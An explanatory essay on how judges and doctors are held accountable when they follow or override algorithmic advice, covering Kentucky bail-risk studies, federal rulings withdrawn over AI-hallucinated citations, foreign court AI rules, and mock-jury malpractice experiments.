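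This method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. Their trends were parallel before the law took effect, but that check covers less than three months because Kentucky had revised the checklist in March. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed who came before the judges. Albright removed those offences from her data.

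Her second method, differences-in-discontinuities, compares only defendants who scored near the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Defendants who scored 13 were much like those who scored 14, but after June 2011 only a score of 13 came with advice to set no money bail. Judges then set no money bail 12.7 percentage points more often for defendants who scored 13 than for those who scored 14. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, since a score of 14 had always carried the "high" label and those defendants more often had a felony conviction. Albright estimates that the advice caused the remaining 6.2 points, an increase of about 40% on a base of 16%.

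Before the law, officers and judges could leave the risk level out of the call, but afterwards they had to discuss it. Some judges may therefore have begun receiving the prediction and the advice at the same time, which would make the advice's effect look larger than it was.

To estimate how many, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk. Both groups received the same advice, so a jump at the line should reflect the label alone. The jump was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges reacted equally strongly whenever they heard the label, they were using it in about 80% of cases before the law. Correcting for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points for marginal cases, or roughly 30 to 40%. The 80% figure is rough because the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 points was not statistically significant.

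She also checked a group of defendants whom judges could see were low risk without the label. They faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of zero, with no previous convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. Their chance of avoiding money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

| Defendants | Base rate of no money bail | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
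| All low and moderate risk | 31% | about 15 | about 50% |
| Just below the high-risk line, corrected for earlier use of scores | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 | 30 to 40% |
| Misdemeanour charge and a score of zero | 66% | 14 to 15 | about 22% |

The 50% and the 30 to 40% describe different defendants, so the second figure is not simply a corrected version of the first. But all three results count against the theory that advice only conveys information about risk. The last result is the most persuasive, because it is hard to think of anything the recommendation could have taught the judges about those defendants' risk.

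### Was it blame?

Albright observed that the Kentucky judges' decisions changed in the way her second theory predicts, and inferred that the judges felt less exposed to blame. Nobody measured blame, and other explanations fit much of the same evidence.

The recommendation came from a statute, and judges may have thought they ought to follow the law. They may have disliked having to give even a short reason for an override. Or they may have treated the advice as a default that is uncomfortable to depart from. Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess develop this last idea mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022).

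The legislature may also have persuaded judges that jail does more harm than they had assumed. In the invented example, raising the harm assigned to detention from 2 to about 2.9 moves the threshold to 29%, as reducing the blame does. But if judges had come to see jail as more harmful for everyone, they should also have become somewhat more lenient with high-risk defendants, and they did not. This explanation therefore works only if judges changed their view of jail just for the defendants named in the law.

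Some evidence from outside Kentucky suggests that judges use advice as cover. Esthappan quotes a judge who admitted sometimes using the score to justify a release that a victim opposed. Many of the hearings Esthappan watched opened with a standard announcement that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When a score was politically awkward, judges prefaced their own view of the case with "despite" the score. Albright cites a press report that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. These remarks are evidence of how judges talk about their decisions, but they don't show how many of the changed decisions in Kentucky depended on having that cover.

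Albright also cites two studies in which recommendations changed decisions in other settings. When clerical errors produced the wrong recommended sentence under state guidelines, actual sentences shifted in the same direction as the errors. When US immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool, releases fell by half, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Neither study isolates the effect of blame any better than hers does.

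A more direct test would compare judges who have more to fear from criticism with judges who have less. If fear of blame affects their decisions, the first group should be more reluctant to release someone against the algorithm's recommendation.

### Judges facing an election

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) made a similar comparison in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, using a court where some judges faced competitive partisan elections and others did not. The paper's online appendix describes 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019, before 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for reelection in 2017. The tool in this court could recommend detention as well as release, and it recommended detention in 20% of cases.

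Just before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow advice to detain. Soon afterwards their decisions returned to normal. In the invented example, an election that raised the blame from 10 to 14 would lower the threshold for release from 20% to about 14%. A judge who releases someone against advice to detain is more exposed, because an opponent can show that the judge ignored a warning. Something similar happened to the district attorney in Milwaukee, who faced calls for removal after a man out on low bail killed people. Critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

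The quick return to normal suggests that the judges had not learned to trust the tool more. The rates at which defendants missed court or were rearrested also changed little, so the additional detentions seem to have done little for public safety. This pattern is consistent with defensive practice, in which judges reduce their own risk of criticism by detaining more defendants.

One election and 17 judges provide limited evidence. A judge who wants votes might also become harsher to please the electorate, without particularly fearing blame for a release. Over the whole period, the judges released 67% of the defendants whom the tool advised them to detain, so fear of blame cannot have governed most of those decisions.

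### When judges override the tool

Frequent overrides would be good if judges were catching the tool's mistakes. Judges often know things that the tool leaves out. In one hearing Esthappan observed, a defence lawyer asked for release because of the defendant's low score. The judge refused because the charge involved a gun with an extended magazine, which the tool did not take into account.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests whether overrides generally help by comparing judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with the tool they were using. Because releasing more defendants leads to more misconduct, the paper compares each judge's results with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, choosing those with the lowest risk scores. On this test, a judge would do worse than the algorithm by releasing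 the wrong people, but not merely by being more cautious.

The calculation needs an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released. The lack of this evidence also protects judges from criticism. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. The researchers could use the rise in misconduct from the strictest judges to the most lenient to project how much there would have been if judges had released everyone below a given score.

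The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, a relative increase of about 15%, compared with letting the algorithm choose the same number of people to release.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of information the tool lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting money bail. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

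After a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants who had no connection to the arrest. Misconduct did not detectably change. The researchers interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Fear of similar news coverage would produce the same behaviour, and the data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

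These results are too limited to prove that judges should always defer, because they come from one city and one tool and depend on the projection for people who stayed in jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe another study with the opposite result, in which the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations misclassified defendants more often than unaided judges did and were needlessly harsh in requiring cash bail. A rule that made it harder for judges to override the tool would have prevented many bad decisions in the first court but might also have prevented some good ones in the second.

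### Why the overall effect is still modest

The 30 to 40% increase for marginal defendants in Kentucky is relative. It meant that about five or six more people in every hundred avoided money bail, which partly explains why the effect seems so much larger than the modest overall effects that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found in their review.

Albright also measured the terms that judges set, but more lenient terms did not always lead to more releases. Using a different sample, Stevenson and Doleac found that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose only from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Before the law, 63% of these defendants were released even though judges spared only about 31% of them money bail, so many of the rest must have paid. Defendants who would have paid saved money when judges became more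 lenient, but they did not spend less time in jail.

Within a couple of years, even this increase had disappeared, and the release rate was lower than before the reform. Megan Stevenson's earlier *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), based on more than a million Kentucky cases, likewise found that judges significantly changed how they set bail and that releases rose slightly, but that both effects eroded.

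Most of the studies in the review examine what happens when a court introduces a tool, whereas Albright examined what advice adds to a prediction that judges already have. Many also measure different outcomes from Albright's. In the first randomised trial in a working court, judges received the Public Safety Assessment in a random selection of the 1,891 cases and decided the rest without it. When they had it, they followed its recommendations 70% of the time but made about as many mistakes as without it, both in releasing people who reoffended and in restricting people who would not have. This result doesn't contradict Albright's, because advice can make a judge feel safer about a decision without making the decision more accurate. But it is evidence against the hope that giving judges a score will by itself improve their judgement.

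Kentucky judges varied widely around the average. Some released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others released almost none that way. The median judge did so for only 37%, rejecting the state's recommendation about two-thirds of the time. According to The Intercept (2020), a 2019 study also found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and demand cash bail when the defendant was black.

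The cost-of-error model helps explain why so many judges rejected the advice. The recommendation may have reduced the blame for a release that went wrong, but it added none for needless detention, so a judge who ignored it and required money bail still ran almost no risk of public criticism. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that who appoints judges matters too. New Jersey's jail population fell steeply after a bail reform that included a risk tool, and its judges are appointed by governors, two of whom in succession had championed reform. But New Jersey overhauled its whole bail system at the same time, so it is unclear from the comparison how much of the fall was due to the judges' incentives.

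## Two federal judges who withdrew rulings containing AI errors

The tools in Wisconsin and Kentucky gave judges a score or advice. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request, can also write the reasons for a ruling. It sometimes invents plausible quotations, cases or facts, which lawyers call hallucinations. In July 2025, lawyers found such errors in rulings by two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi. Each judge withdrew his ruling the day after the lawyers pointed out the errors.

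Anyone can discover that a quotation is false by opening the cited decision, without understanding how a chatbot works. The opacity that made Eric Loomis's risk score hard to challenge is therefore a poor excuse here. The two cases are a fairly clean test of how far judges answer for AI errors they could have caught.

### What reached the docket

Neals was hearing a suit by investors who accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading them, and on June 30, 2025 he refused to dismiss it. On July 22 the company's lawyers sent him a list of errors in the opinion. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later set out the errors in a letter to Neals. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that the cited sources did not contain, including an executive's announcement that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". What the company had said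 was the main issue in the suit. The opinion also attributed quotations to decisions that do not contain them. It reported that courts had refused to dismiss earlier suits when they had in fact dismissed them, and these errors favoured the result Neals reached. On August 19 he issued a new opinion with the same result.

The Mississippi case concerned a 2025 state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. On July 20 Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order, to stop the state enforcing the law. According to Grassley's (2025) letter to him, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the record. The state's lawyers objected two days later, and Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version. According to ABA Journal's *'No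 further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, the new version carried a filing stamp of July 20, although Wingate had signed it on July 22. He called the errors clerical and, on August 1, refused the state's request to put the original back on the public docket and explain what had gone wrong.

### What the judges said about their own part

Neither judge mentioned AI publicly until Grassley wrote to them in October. They replied through the director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure, against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk, a junior lawyer who helps a judge research and draft, had used the AI tool Perplexity to compile public information from the docket.

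Both judges also said that an early draft had gone onto the docket by mistake, without the several rounds of review that their opinions normally receive. Their letters, dated a day apart, share some sentences, which suggests that they or their advisers worked from a common text. Neither judge explained who had posted the draft or whether he had read it himself. Either a judge checked the draft badly and missed the errors, or an order suspending a state law took effect in his name before he had read the reasons in it.

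Neals blamed "human error" and called the episode "unfortunate and unforeseeable". But his chambers already had a spoken rule against using generative AI for research or drafting, so he had foreseen the danger. Wingate came closer to accepting responsibility. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and wrote that it was his job to ensure the cases he relied on were real. He also defended the word "clerical", arguing that his chambers had failed to confirm some information but had not erred in its core legal reasoning. That argument is hard to accept for the four missing declarations, because judges usually rely on declarations as evidence when they grant emergency orders.

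Both judges said they had taken appropriate action over the staff member's conduct. The intern and the clerk did misuse the tools, and the judges did not name them. Still, the judges' response fits Elish's account of blame falling on the nearest human, except that here that person worked for the judge who had the authority to decide. Grassley rejected the defence, arguing in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal.

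His one mistake was telling Neals that the August opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. In a footnote to the August opinion, the court acknowledges that it "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". But the footnote does not mention errors or AI, so someone who read only that opinion would not learn why the court withdrew the draft.

Neals has since put his ban in writing and added to his review procedure. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft before it reaches him, with a printout of each cited case attached. The second clerk should be able to catch an invented case from the printouts, but would also have to check the record to catch an invented witness.

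### The consequences for a judge

Both judges corrected their rulings quickly because the losing side in each case had lawyers who checked them. A party without a lawyer might well have trusted the quotations.

An appeal was of little use against Neals's ruling, because a party usually can't immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a suit. In Mississippi, an appeal led to the heaviest consequence either judge has faced. Wingate had gone on to grant a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the court decides the case. On October 22, 2026, fifteen months after the first faulty order, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, vacated the injunction and ordered the case transferred to another judge. Appeals courts routinely overturn injunctions but seldom take a case away from a judge. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated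 parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists a nonexistent case among the flaws in Wingate's orders, along with the false parties and quotations.

Anyone may file a complaint against a federal judge under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980. The chief judge of the circuit reviews it first and can dismiss it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes one such dismissal, of a Justice Department complaint against Judge James Boasberg. Chief judges dismiss complaints that only dispute the merits of a ruling, and they may close a matter that the accused judge has already corrected. If a complaint goes further, a council of judges can censure the judge or stop assigning them new cases. Councils do use these powers, and Law360's *Newman's Roadblocks Guide Judicial Conduct Reform Bill* refers to the continuing suspension of Judge Pauline Newman. But law professors quoted in Law360's *Fed.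 Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* did not expect Neals or Wingate to be disciplined, and no public discipline of either appears to have followed. Judicial immunity also rules out damages.

That leaves publicity, which led the judges to explain their errors. Wingate told the parties in August that he owed them no explanation, then gave one to a senator in October. The parties had the best claim to an explanation because the order bound them, but they had no way to compel one.

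### What happens to lawyers

In September 2025 a magistrate judge dealing with another case assigned to Wingate ordered a lawyer to explain, under oath, how nonexistent authorities had got into a brief. Other lawyers have fared worse:

- A Mississippi lawyer had to pay more than $20,000 and take a course on AI hallucinations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). The judge had not established that the lawyer used AI and was only highly suspicious.
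- A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs, as reported in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.
- In New York, a lawyer whose false citations had already ended the case had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
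- One lawyer received professional discipline in four states over citations in two motions. The Oklahoma Supreme Court's *State of Oklahoma ex rel. OBA v. Reeves* (2026) followed Texas, Tennessee and Alabama. In a passage quoted in The Law Reporters' *Lawyer Faces Fresh Reprimand Over AI ‘Hallucination’ Filings as Fallout Widens* (2026), the court held that signing a filing with unverified AI citations shows "a reckless disregard for the truth".

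These cases made the news, but lighter outcomes are probably much more common. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that a database kept by the lawyer Damien Charlotin held 808 US cases of AI-invented content by March 2026. The share that ended in a penalty is unknown because the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) does not track AI sanctions on lawyers nationally.

Some of the difference in treatment between lawyers and judges is justified. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that it has a proper basis, and a false citation may mislead the court. If officials could fine judges for errors in their opinions, they could also use fines to punish rulings they disliked. Lawyers who promptly withdraw a bad filing and admit what happened often receive light penalties too, and Neals withdrew his opinion within a day.

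But judicial independence does not require anyone to protect an invented witness, which is not a legal opinion. Errors by judges and lawyers also impose similar costs on the lawyers who find them. In New York the lawyers who found the false citations got their money back, while those who found the errors in New Jersey and Mississippi had no comparable remedy against the judge. The difference in the duty to explain is the least defensible. The lawyer in Wingate's court had to account for the errors under oath, while Wingate refused to explain for almost three months and then answered in an unsworn letter. A rule could require a judge who withdraws a ruling to state on the docket what was false and how it got there. It would not expose anyone to punishment for a legal view, and it would have treated Wingate and the lawyer alike on the point that matters most to the parties.

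### Guidance in place of rules

On July 31, 2025, eight days after the two withdrawals, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent every federal judge and their staff interim guidance written by an advisory task force. The guidance recommends that users independently check all AI output and not delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding a case, to AI. It reminds judges and staff that they are accountable for all work done with AI's help, but advises them only to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. The Administrative Office described all of these points as suggestions.

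No permanent national policy seems to have replaced it. In June 2026 each of the 94 federal districts was still responsible for its own policy, according to Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, cited in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). Rodriguez also helped run a survey of federal judges, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). It went to a random sample of 502 judges, but only 112 answered, so the figures are rough. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, and about 22% did so weekly or daily. Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* reports that roughly a third allow AI in their chambers, nearly a quarter have no official policy, and 61% had not been offered training or did not know whether they had. Neals had a policy and the intern ignored it, which is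 a reason to doubt that a policy is enough by itself.

Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma judge has also admitted issuing fictitious citations generated by AI. The bill, which State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced in November 2026, would make it misconduct for a New York judge to issue an order containing "fabricated legal authority". The state's judicial conduct commission would decide how culpable the judge was, whether the fabrication affected the outcome and what penalty to impose. Hinchey says it would be the first such law in the country and hopes to pass it in 2027.

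The New York bill would not apply to federal judges. Even for state judges, its definition looks too narrow because it covers only nonexistent statutes and case law. Wingate's first order contained invented parties and witnesses and misquoted a real statute. A New York judge who made only those errors might not commit the new offence, though inventing witnesses is arguably worse than inventing a citation.

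### A Colombian judge who disclosed his prompts

Colombia's Constitutional Court has considered a case in which a judge openly used ChatGPT. A mother had sued a health insurer to exempt her autistic son from therapy fees. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, upheld an order in the boy's favour and included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the ruling. One question was whether an autistic child is exempt from such fees, and ChatGPT answered yes.

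In ruling T-323 of August 2024, the Constitutional Court held that Padilla had not violated due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before using the chatbot. The court ruled that AI can support a judge but not replace human reasoning, and that judges who use it must be open about it, verify the output and remain responsible. It ordered the body that administers the judiciary to write guidelines, which followed that December.

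The finding that Padilla decided first is open to the same doubt as Judge Horne's assurance that Loomis's scores had made no difference. The order of paragraphs in a ruling does not prove the order in which the judge decided. But because Padilla had disclosed the exchange, a higher court could at least compare the chatbot's answers with the law. In the American cases, the parties could only guess from the errors that AI had been used. Padilla's disclosure drew criticism around the world even though the result of his ruling stood, whereas a judge who quietly uses a chatbot and checks its work avoids such criticism. If disclosure is optional, as it is under the US guidance, a cautious judge has good reason not to volunteer it.

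### Chinese courts and the duty to explain a refusal

China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI to lower courts in December 2022. Under the opinion, AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI results serve only as a reference, and the judge is responsible for the decision. Users may also decline the AI's help or stop using it at any time.

That last provision is hard to reconcile with a widely repeated July 2022 report in the *South China Morning Post*. Drawing on an article by court technology officials, the newspaper reported that Chinese judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing, for the record, whenever they rejected its recommendation. The December opinion imposes neither duty. The report may accurately describe software in some courts at the time, but it is weak evidence of a national rule. A 2020 rule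 on precedents may have added to the impression that such a rule existed. When a party relies on one of the Supreme People's Court's official guiding cases, the judge must say in the judgment whether he followed it and why. But that duty concerns human decisions, and it applies whether or not the judge agrees with them.

If judges had to explain their decisions only when they disagreed with an AI system, they would override it less often, even if nobody punished them for disagreeing. Suppose a judge values a correct decision at 10 and the trouble of writing an explanation at 2. She must choose between her own view and the system's, and believes that hers is right with probability *p*. Following her own view is worth 10*p* − 2, and following the system is worth 10(1 − *p*). She therefore overrides the system only if *p* is above 60%, whereas without the duty to explain the threshold would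 be 50%. When she thinks the system is probably wrong but is no more than 60% sure, she follows it anyway.

The effect could be larger in practice, because an inspector can also quote a written refusal if the case goes badly, while silent agreement leaves nothing to criticise. Or it could be very small, since Kentucky's bail judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the advice, and they still departed from it often.

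Fewer overrides would sometimes be an improvement, since having to write down a reason might have stopped some of the poor overrides that Angelova and colleagues found. The lasting harm is to the record, because a court that collects reasons only for overrides cannot distinguish a judge who examined the recommendation and agreed from one who never looked at it. People may then mistake the court's high rate of agreement for evidence that the system is accurate.

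Requiring a reason for either choice removes the bias. In the example, the 2 then counts against both options, and the threshold returns to 50%. Judges would probably use stock phrases if they had to give reasons in every case, so a court might do better to require reasons for a random sample of agreements, chosen after the judge has decided.

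## Mock malpractice trials and the incentive to agree with the AI

Judges will override a model less often if they have to explain each override. Doctors face harsher pressure to agree with a model, because a patient who comes to harm after a doctor rejects its advice can sue for damages, and a jury may have to decide whether rejecting the advice was negligent.

Real verdicts on this question are scarce. Radiologists use AI extensively, but their field has few precedents, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, and the rest can take years. Precedents may come faster than they did for older technology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives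 Leonard Berlin's figures for Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit involving ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, compared with eight years for CT and four for MRI.

Members of the public asked to act as jurors in invented cases already seem willing to blame doctors for rejecting an AI's advice. In a 2019 passage quoted by HealthExec, Price and colleagues reasoned from legal doctrine that reliance on AI would become a defence for departing from standard care "well before" courts held doctors liable for rejecting its advice.

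### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues published the main experiment on diagnosis in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They had 1,334 American adults read about a lawsuit against a radiologist. In one case the radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and the patient suffered irreversible damage. In the other he missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. Participants answered a single question, whether the radiologist had met his duty of care, and the researchers counted "no" as siding with the plaintiff.

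Each case had five versions, which differed only in what they revealed about AI. The first did not mention it. In the next two, the AI had also called the scan clear, and participants in one of these versions learned that 1% of the scans it calls clear contain an abnormality (its false omission rate). In the last two, the AI had flagged the abnormality, and participants in one of these versions learned that half of its flags are false alarms (its false discovery rate). The table gives the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff in four of the versions, as reported in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025). Its labels are matched to the university's own account.

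| What participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% false omission rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI correctly flagged the abnormality, the share of participants who sided against him was about 17 percentage points higher in the bleed case and 14 higher in the cancer case than when no AI was used. When the AI made the same mistake he did, the share was only 6 points lower in the bleed case and 2 lower in the cancer case than with no AI, and neither difference was statistically significant. Roughly 130 people judged each version, so each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

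Bernstein calls the increase an "AI penalty". In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), he suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know that it makes errors. The fifth version supports this view, since participants who learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms were less inclined to blame the radiologist for dismissing one.

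His explanation fits the other disclosure less well. A false omission rate of 1% makes the AI look very reliable when it marks a scan as clear. Participants may have reasoned that if such a good system missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see. Error rates can therefore help a radiologist either by discrediting an AI result that contradicted his reading or by adding weight to one that matched it. In either case his lawyers need the figures, and a rate measured on another hospital's patients may not apply to his own patients.

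More than half the participants blamed the radiologist even when the case did not mention AI. Berlin described the likely reason long before these experiments. Once someone points out an abnormality on a scan, even a layperson can see it, and jurors find it hard to excuse a trained specialist who didn't. If an AI flagged the abnormality, the radiologist had it pointed out to him before he made his decision. Some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images, according to the review *Radiologist burnout*, so a plaintiff's lawyer could show the jury what the radiologist dismissed.

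### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

The same group tested a possible protection in a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors wanted to give t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots but makes a bleed worse, and ordered a CT scan to rule out bleeding. The AI correctly flagged a bleed on the scan, but the radiologist reported none, and the drug caused irreversible brain damage.

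For one group of participants, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. For the other, he read it without the AI, then again with the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion. In the single-read group, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the double-read group. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the double-read rate is close to the rate without any AI in the earlier experiment. The second reading removed almost all of the added liability, although the patient's outcome was the same.

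Participants may have given the radiologist credit for reading the scan twice, or for forming his own opinion before the AI could influence it. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, leaves both explanations open. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, would have helped distinguish between them. The answer matters to hospitals because a second full reading takes time. If participants were crediting the independent opinion, a short note written before the AI's result appears might be enough.

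A note written before seeing the AI's output would also have medical value. In AJMC's interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said that radiologists seem to be more accurate overall with AI, but that a wrong output can lead them into errors they would not have made alone. A radiologist who has already recorded her opinion at least has to notice that she is changing it. Judge Horne could likewise have recorded his own opinion before opening Eric Loomis's COMPAS report.

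But the note could also be used against her. Suppose she spots a bleed, the AI calls the scan clear, and she changes her mind. The note would then show that she gave up a correct diagnosis, and jurors might blame her more than if she had never written it down. Neither experiment included this case.

### Advice about treatment

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied treatment instead of diagnosis in an earlier paper, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* In March 2020 they recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults, who read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated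 from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with a higher rating implying less liability.

Price and colleagues' analysis implied that the doctor would be safest giving the standard dose, whatever the AI recommended. The ratings did not follow that pattern:

| The doctor's decision | Dose given | Mean rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted standard advice | Standard | 5.77 |
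| Accepted unusual advice | Unusual | 5.09 |
| Rejected unusual advice | Standard | 4.55 |
| Rejected standard advice | Unusual | 3.87 |

Participants rated a doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the AI's advice more favorably than one who rejected the advice and gave the usual dose. On average, following the AI raised the rating by about 1.2 points, and giving standard care raised it by about 0.7.

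Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who finished the survey, nearly all for failing comprehension checks. More participants passed the checks in the versions where the doctor accepted the AI's advice than in those where he rejected it, which could have distorted the comparison, though they report that the results hold when everyone is included. A more basic limit is that every version had an AI in it, so nobody can tell whether following the AI protected the doctor or rejecting it exposed him.

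The same three researchers, with three new colleagues, later repeated the experiment in two countries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, surveyed American and German adults in 2023, and German doctors in 2023 and 2024. They included the doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides a malpractice case. After exclusions, the mean ratings were:

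| The doctor's decision | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted standard advice | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted unusual advice | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All three groups rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower than one who accepted it. When the advice was unusual, their ratings differed little between doctors who accepted it and those who rejected it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not deter doctors from using AI for personalised treatment.

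The American results repeat the earlier ranking, but the effect is much smaller. Following the AI added about 1.2 points in 2020 and only about 0.4 in 2023. This decline makes the 2020 figure a poor guide to how a jury would react today. But the surveys used different recruitment companies and slightly different wording, so the decline doesn't prove that Americans became less impressed by AI.

The German doctors were more lenient than either group of laypeople, and they rated a colleague who followed unusual advice as highly as one who followed standard advice. Experts therefore share the tendency to favour agreement with the AI, and may have it more strongly, so expert witnesses can't be relied on to correct it in laypeople.

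### What an online jury leaves out

Jurors in a real trial hear lawyers and opposing experts, often for days, while the participants in these studies read a short description. A defense expert might have made jurors more forgiving by explaining that the bleed was faint, or that radiologists dismiss dozens of false flags a week, though the plaintiff's expert would have argued the opposite. Participants in the *NEJM AI* study also could not find against the hospital or the software company, since they were asked only about the radiologist.

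The mock jurors also decided alone. Discussion might correct a naive belief that AI is always right, but it could also magnify the effect of the flag. Suppose that twelve jurors form their first opinions independently and that whichever side starts with a majority wins. If each juror has a 50% chance of favouring the plaintiff, at least seven will do so about 39% of the time. If each has a 72.9% chance, the figure is about 92%. A 23-point gap between individuals would become a gap of more than 50 points between juries. Real deliberation is less mechanical, but there is no reason to assume it would shrink the penalty.

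The patient was injured in every version, so the studies estimate the chance that a doctor is found liable once harm has occurred. They don't measure how often following or rejecting an AI leads to harm. A doctor who is confident that a recommended dose is dangerous protects the patient and herself by refusing it, even if jurors would be less forgiving in the rare case where she was mistaken.

### When agreeing protects the doctor

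Jury reactions could lead a doctor to agree with an AI that she thinks is probably wrong. In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) work out when this would benefit a doctor who thinks only about her own liability. They call a completely opaque system an "Oracle" because it gives a diagnosis without any reasons.

If the doctor's final diagnosis is right, she pays nothing. If she rejects a correct AI diagnosis, she bears the full liability, written as −L. If she agrees with a wrong one, she bears a smaller loss, X, between −L and 0, because the AI's agreement is evidence that her mistake was not careless, and because she can argue that a defective product misled her and the manufacturer should pay some or all of the damages.

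| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor agrees | 0 | X |
| Doctor disagrees | −L | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right. Agreeing has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)X, and disagreeing has an expected payoff of −*p*L. Agreeing is therefore better for her when

*p* > X / (X − L).

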